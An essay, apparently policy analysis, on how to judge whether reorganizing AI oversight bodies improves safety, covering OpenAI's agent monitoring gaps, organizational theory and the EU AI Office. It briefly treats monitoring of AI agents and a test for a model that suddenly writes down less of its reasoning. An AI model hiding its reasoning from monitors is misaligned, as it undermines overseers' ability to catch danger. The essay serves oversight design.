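In 2026, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI then extended the monitoring to cover more of its work. The change can't be credited to the testers alone, because the Hugging Face incident had exposed the same kind of weakness. But the episode helps explain why testing is often a more reliable way to improve oversight than restructuring.

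A test can identify a particular gap, such as a type of training run that nobody is watching. Engineers can then close the gap, and the testers can check whether they did. Moving a team to another executive doesn't reveal the gap, but it may make people more willing to fix it, which helps if management had been ignoring warnings. The repair in this case was expensive enough that someone with authority had to approve it. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

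The gaps also existed before the reported disbanding of Preparedness, so having a separate team had not prevented them, though this doesn't show that integration would have. An evaluator could test the difference directly by sending planted test results through the new structure. The most useful case would combine two findings that look harmless on their own, such as a moderate gain in hacking ability and a sudden drop in how much of its reasoning the model writes down. If the leader for each subject approves their own part and nobody connects the two, OpenAI has lost a check that a central team was supposed to provide.

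### Records that would settle the dispute

OpenAI probably already has most of the necessary records. An inspector would want them for at least a year before and after July 2026.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Reports to the Safety Advisory Group, with authors and dates | Who took over each of the Preparedness team's tasks, and whether anyone still combines the risks |
| The group's recommendations and the leaders' decisions | Whether leaders accept costly objections as often as before |
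| Test logs for each model | How many days inside and outside testers had before the decision |
| Drafts of system cards, with the edits | Whether anyone softened findings after the testers had finished |
| Personnel records for each specialty | Whether experts left, and who replaced them |
| Messages about Astra from 1 to 18 August | Who proposed the pauses, who resisted, and which reporting line the warning followed |

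The messages about Astra could be the strongest evidence on a single decision. If a cyber specialist working inside a research team gave the warning and Glaese acted the same day, that would support integration. If nobody acted on the warning until someone cited the framework or the Hugging Face incident, that would support the sceptics.

The board's committee is in the best position to inspect these records because it oversees the whole company and can act on what it finds. But it depends on the company's staff for information and does not have to publish its conclusions.

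Regulators could see part of the material. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May that explains how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The EU code asks companies to define who is responsible for managing severe risks and to give those people enough resources. The EU's AI Office can demand information, and the code gives it a direct reason to ask who took over from Scandinaro, but less reason to read old messages about an internal argument.

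OpenAI could also invite an outside reviewer, as Anthropic did when it let METR examine an internal risk report. The reviewer would need to see both the accepted and rejected recommendations, and would need a guarantee that OpenAI could remove dangerous technical details from the review but not criticism.

OpenAI could settle the narrower dispute over whether Preparedness still exists with much less information. It could list the tasks it gave the team in 2023 and name the position responsible for each on 1 July and 1 September 2026. The list would fit on one page and disclose nothing that could help an attacker.

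## Keeping a reorganization from being counted as its own success

The US, British and OpenAI reorganizations had no public, measurable aims, so their supporters could present the new structure itself as the achievement. This is common, and several scholars have tried to explain why. Their explanations help identify what an organization should commit to before it restructures.

### Why restructuring looks like progress

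A minister or executive can publish a new organization chart the day they approve it. The results may take years, and by then that person has often moved to another job. Leaders therefore have a reason to restructure even when they doubt it will help. Vogelsang-Coombs and Cummins (1982) observe in *Reorganizations and Reforms* that people can put a lot of energy into preparing the tools of government because preparation is "the promise of performance yet to come". They count 100 reorganization plans sent to the US Congress between 1949 and 1978.

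Restructuring can also interrupt the data that would have shown a failure. Suppose a testing unit found 60%, 55% and then 50% of planted faults over three years. After a merger, it adopts new test cases and finds 58%, which its managers report as an eight-point recovery. If staff had also run the old cases that year, they would have found 46%. The new cases are about 12 points easier, and the decline has continued. This can happen without anyone intending it, because new managers often want new categories and software, sometimes for good reasons.

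In a 1957 Harper's Magazine article recalling his army service in Burma, the American Charlton Ogburn called reorganizing "a wonderful method" for "creating the illusion of progress". The line became a popular saying, often wrongly credited to the Roman writer Petronius. It is one veteran's complaint rather than evidence, though many employees evidently recognize the experience.

### Theories of symbolic reorganization

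*Organizing Political Life* (March and Olson, 1983) examines twelve attempts at comprehensive reorganization of American government in the twentieth century. The attempts frustrated presidents and seemed to have no major effect on costs, efficiency or control, yet politicians kept reviving the idea. The paper concludes that the rhetoric and ritual of reorganization affirm "an interpretation of life" at least as much as they provide a basis for short-run decisions. A leader who reorganizes is showing that people can improve government by design, and that message has political value even if nothing improves. The study covers only sweeping plans, which were a small fraction of all administrative changes. Moving one testing team is a much more limited project, and it could work where a plan for the whole government failed.

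Meyer and Rowan (1977) explain in *Institutionalized Organizations* that a structure can also benefit an organization without improving its work. People expect a proper organization to have certain things, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. An organization that adopts them looks responsible, so it gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, regardless of how well they work. If the structure doesn't suit the work, managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Staff then organize the real work informally, goals stay vague, and inspections become ceremonial. Performance data also go unseen; in one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

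Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than a high school graduate. AI testing is more like schooling, because a reassuring report can come from a safe model or from a weak test. Meyer and Rowan add that how easily an organization's output can be judged may change over time. Planted faults and retests would make a testing body's results easier to judge, so it would gain less from appearances. Their article is a theoretical argument with examples, so it doesn't show how common decoupling is.

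In *Organizational Reforms as Routines*, the organization theorist Nils Brunsson argues that large organizations reform themselves as a routine, and that reforms depend on a supply of problems, solutions and forgetfulness. Large organizations have plenty of problems, and people who sell solutions often supply suitable problems too. Forgetfulness is necessary because people who remembered that a similar reform had failed might not try again. Consultants who have seen little of the long-term effects of reforms add to this forgetfulness. Wettenhall (2011), in *Organisational amnesia*, describes a similar problem using mostly Australian examples, and expects reformers to do better if they pay more attention to administrative history.

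Skelley (2000), in *Radical Institutionalism and Public Administration*, admires Brunsson's work but thinks he is more confident than his few case studies justify. Löwstedt (1991), in *Structures and processes in administrative change*, objects to what he sees as Brunsson's unspoken assumption that an organization's members always act cynically. This objection is useful to evaluators because a manager can sincerely believe in a reorganization and still be wrong about it, so asking for evidence doesn't imply an accusation.

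Terry Moe, in his 1989 chapter in Chubb's *Can the Government Govern?*, blames political bargaining for ineffective agencies. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes on the chapter, quotes him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." An agency's opponents usually have a say in its design. They ask for procedures that let them appeal and delay its decisions, and for ways that politicians can interfere with it. Its supporters also accept a worse design because they fear losing power later, so they restrict the agency with detailed rules that their opponents will find hard to undo. Presidents then add their own controls. One of Moe's cases is the US workplace safety agency, where business interests won a fragmented structure and labour unions won awkward mechanisms for forcing the agency to act.

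If Moe is right, a structure can fail at oversight and still give some of the people who bargained over it what they wanted. An evaluator should therefore ask who requested each feature of a new body, and why. EU governments bargained in this way in 2026, when they worked on a draft that restricted the AI Office, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. They may have wanted to leave some supervision to national authorities that know their own industries, so the restrictions don't show that they opposed the office's mission.

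### What names and structures can change

The sceptics' theories explain why a useless reorganization might happen, but they don't show that every reorganization is useless. Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, argue that structure can affect how a regulator behaves and performs, down to the level of individual employees. They examine, among other things, a regulator's relationship with its political overseers. For an AI testing body, that relationship can determine whether an unwelcome finding becomes public.

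Even the sceptics allow that symbols can have real effects. March and Olson think people influence administration in the long run by gradually changing what it means to those involved. Skelley writes that Brunsson and a co-author accept that a reform can change employees' ideas about their purpose, draw attention to problems, and affect how outsiders see the organization.

Legitimacy also matters more to a testing institute than to most bodies, because developers often give it access voluntarily. If a new name makes them willing to hand over models earlier, the name change has improved the first step of the oversight chain. The US centre's renamings may have helped it in this way. A name can also affect recruitment, since a security specialist might apply to a security institute but ignore an advertisement from a general standards office.

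An evaluator can check these effects by counting qualified applicants per post, or by asking developers when and why they decided to cooperate. More applicants don't count as better oversight, though, until the new recruits find flaws that their predecessors would have missed.

Critics of reorganization sometimes call it "boxology", the shuffling of boxes on an organization chart. Government Executive's *Moving Beyond ‘Boxology’* defended the first Trump administration's reorganization plan partly by arguing that it belonged to a wider strategy that also covered technology, data and civil service reform. A new structure may well work better with such support, but the more these other changes contribute, the less of any improvement evaluators can attribute to the structure.

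### When restructuring is the right remedy

A simple way to recognize a structural problem is to imagine excellent new people in every post. If the new head of testing would face the same pressure to stay quiet as the old one, the problem is structural. Japan's old nuclear regulator had such a problem because it belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. If good new people would solve the problem, hiring them is probably cheaper than restructuring.

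Even a structural problem may have a smaller remedy. The table gives some typical cases.

| Problem | Smaller remedy | Restructure if |
|---|---|---|
| The executive who wants to launch a model also manages its testers | Let testers take objections straight to the board | The executive would still control their pay and promotion |
| Two teams repeat each other's tests | A shared log and timetable | Separate budgets or secrecy rules prevent sharing |
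| Specialists turn down jobs | Higher pay | The parent department's pay scale forbids it |
| Developers refuse access | A legal duty to provide it | The law can give that power only to a different body |

Restructuring is justified if it would remove the problem, no smaller remedy would, and the likely benefit outweighs a year or so of disruption. Even an urgent conflict of interest doesn't justify skipping the baseline measurement.

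### What to commit to beforehand

The organization should set the baseline before it announces the change, give a copy of the figures to someone outside the organization for safekeeping, and keep using the old definitions and test cases alongside any new ones for at least a year.

Where possible, the old and new arrangements should run side by side for a while. If the reorganization changes the route by which findings reach decision-makers, a coin toss can decide which route each finding takes. Chance then determines the comparison, so managers can't send the easy cases down the route they prefer. Suppose 40 findings arrive in six months, 20 go each way, and waiting times typically vary by about 10 days (a standard deviation of 10). The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

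10 × √(1/20 + 1/20) ≈ 3.2 days

The trial would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of about nine days (2.8 × 3.2), but it would probably miss a difference of three days. Urgent findings should go by both routes at once, because an experiment shouldn't delay a warning about an immediate danger. Some changes don't allow a parallel run. For instance, a team can't be both independent and part of the research department, although a few of its former members could write separate assessments of the same models for six months.

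The evaluator should not report to the person who ordered the change, and needs a written right to see case files, including classified ones, and to publish conclusions. Security staff can remove dangerous details, as long as the evaluator can publish how many passages they removed. The plan should limit this scrutiny to the reorganization and exclude the testers' daily work, because having to justify every finding twice could stop a testing body from publishing anything. According to Wikisum's notes, Moe found that an agency's opponents like to demand "objective" assessments of its decisions.

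The plan also needs a review date and a result that would count as failure. Suppose a unit detected 60% of faults before the change, or 48 of 80 planted faults on average. If the plan counts 35 or fewer as failure, an unchanged unit will almost never fail, but a unit whose true rate has dropped to 50% will fail only about 16% of the time, so a serious decline would usually be missed. If the threshold is 41, the unit that declined would fail about 63% of the time and an unchanged unit about 7% of the time. For a body that looks for dangerous flaws, the stricter threshold is probably better, since a false alarm only leads to another round of tests.

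### A trial before a permanent change

In 2010, after finding that the British government could not show the value of its reorganizations, the National Audit Office recommended a "cool-off" period for changes to departments. Most staff would stay in their existing organizations, while ministers would get a small support team and new reporting lines. After two years, a review would decide whether to make more permanent changes.

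The auditors also wanted ministers to give Parliament a statement whenever they announced a significant reorganization. The statement would set out the expected costs, show how the benefits justified them, explain how officials would measure both, and identify the activities the government would cut to pay for the change. The body's annual report would give planned and actual costs and financial benefits, and set a date for a final report. If that date was more than three years away, Parliament would get an interim report at three years. A central team with the authority to insist on conditions would check all this.

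Such a trial is easy to reverse, and it keeps an AI testing body's figures comparable because the same people keep running the same tests. But a new reporting line, which the auditors treat as a minor disruption, may be the most important change a testing body can undergo, because a superior who wants to block a report can do so on the first day of the trial. Control over publication should therefore stay where it was until the review. Two years is also a long time in AI, so an interim check after one year makes sense.

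Supporters of the change have a reason to collect good evidence if an inconclusive review means the old arrangement returns, but a reason not to if the new one stays unless someone proves harm. The auditors didn't specify which should happen, saying only that permanent change should follow "if appropriate".

### The EU's evaluation of its AI Office

*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, already requires the Commission to evaluate one AI oversight body, the AI Office, by 2 August 2028 and report to the European Parliament and the Council. The evaluation must cover how the office functions, whether its powers are sufficient, and whether it needs an upgrade or more resources.

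The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, expanded the office's powers two years before that deadline. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) explains that the office previously supervised AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. The office now also supervises systems from other companies in the same corporate group, with some exceptions, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

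The final text, published by the Council of the European Union (2026), makes the office the only supervisor of these systems. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. The office can make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The text entitles the office to "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It does not amend Article 112, so the 2028 evaluation still stands.

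That evaluation will have trouble separating the effect of the office's new powers from the effects of other changes. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the start of the new powers to 2 August 2026, the same day the office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The office never enforced those rules within its old remit, so there is no baseline for judging the wider one. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. The Commission will have at most eight months of evidence on how the office enforces them, and Article 112(5) sets no date for a second evaluation.

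The Commission will also be evaluating itself. Under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, the AI Office is a function of the Commission, and any reference to the office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The questions are also tilted towards expansion, since they cover whether the office needs more power and money but not whether the powers it gained in 2026 made any difference.

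Two provisions of the Omnibus could still help outsiders. When a national authority asks the office to look into a suspected breach, the office has four months to announce whether it will act. The share of requests it answers on time would be a clear measure, but a quick refusal would count as a success, so the Commission should report refusals separately. The office must also publish its decisions in these cases. On a plain reading, that includes decisions to close a case without finding a breach. Outsiders could then calculate how often its completed investigations find a breach, though they still couldn't see the cases it chose not to open.

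The Commission could fix much of this now by publishing the measures it will use, the figures for the office's first months, and a result that would count as failure. It could also invite the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, to check the evidence.

### A model evaluation plan

The plan below is for a hypothetical Model Testing Unit with 40 staff. It fits on one page, and a larger body could use the same rows.

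| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Change | On 1 July 2027 the unit moves from the economy ministry to the prime minister's office. Staff, budget and agreements with developers stay the same. |
| Problem to fix | The ministry's trade division must clear every report, which delays warnings. |
| Smaller remedy | The ministry tried a ten-day limit on clearance in 2026. The division ignored it. |
| Baseline | Figures for 2025 and 2026, before the announcement in March 2027. Reports waited an average of 28 working days for a decision. Testers found 48 of 80 planted faults. |
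| Comparator | The ministry's cyber testing team, which isn't moving. Its reports waited 27 days. |
| Main measure | The fall in the unit's average wait by the second year, minus the comparator's fall. A report still waiting after 60 days counts as 60. |
| Success | A difference of 10 days or more, and none of the failures below. |
| Failure | Any of these: a difference under 4 days; 41 or fewer of 80 new planted faults found; a finding that someone softened without a written technical reason; a task with nobody responsible for 90 days. |
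| Any other result | Inconclusive. The evaluator measures for another year. |
| Parallel run | From July to December 2027, a coin toss sends each non-urgent report by the old or new route. Urgent reports go by both. |
| Other possible causes | Both teams get a new secure messaging system in September 2027. |
| Evaluator | The national audit office, with access to all files and control of its own text. Security staff may remove dangerous details, and the evaluator publishes the number of removals. |
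| Cost | €600,000, which the unit will cover by cancelling its conferences. |
| Reports to parliament | Interim in October 2028, final in October 2029. |
| If the change fails | Within 60 days, the prime minister reverses the move or explains to parliament why not. |
| If another reorganization comes first | The evaluator reports on the results so far, and the unit keeps collecting the same figures. |

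Suppose the unit's average wait falls to 16 days in the second year, and the comparator's falls to 24. The unit's reports arrive 12 days sooner, with three of those days probably due to the messaging system or something else that affected both teams. The other nine days fall just short of success. But the testers find only 40 of the 80 new planted faults, so under the plan the reorganization has failed. The prime minister could still keep the new arrangement, but would have to tell parliament why faster warnings are worth the flaws the unit now seems to miss.
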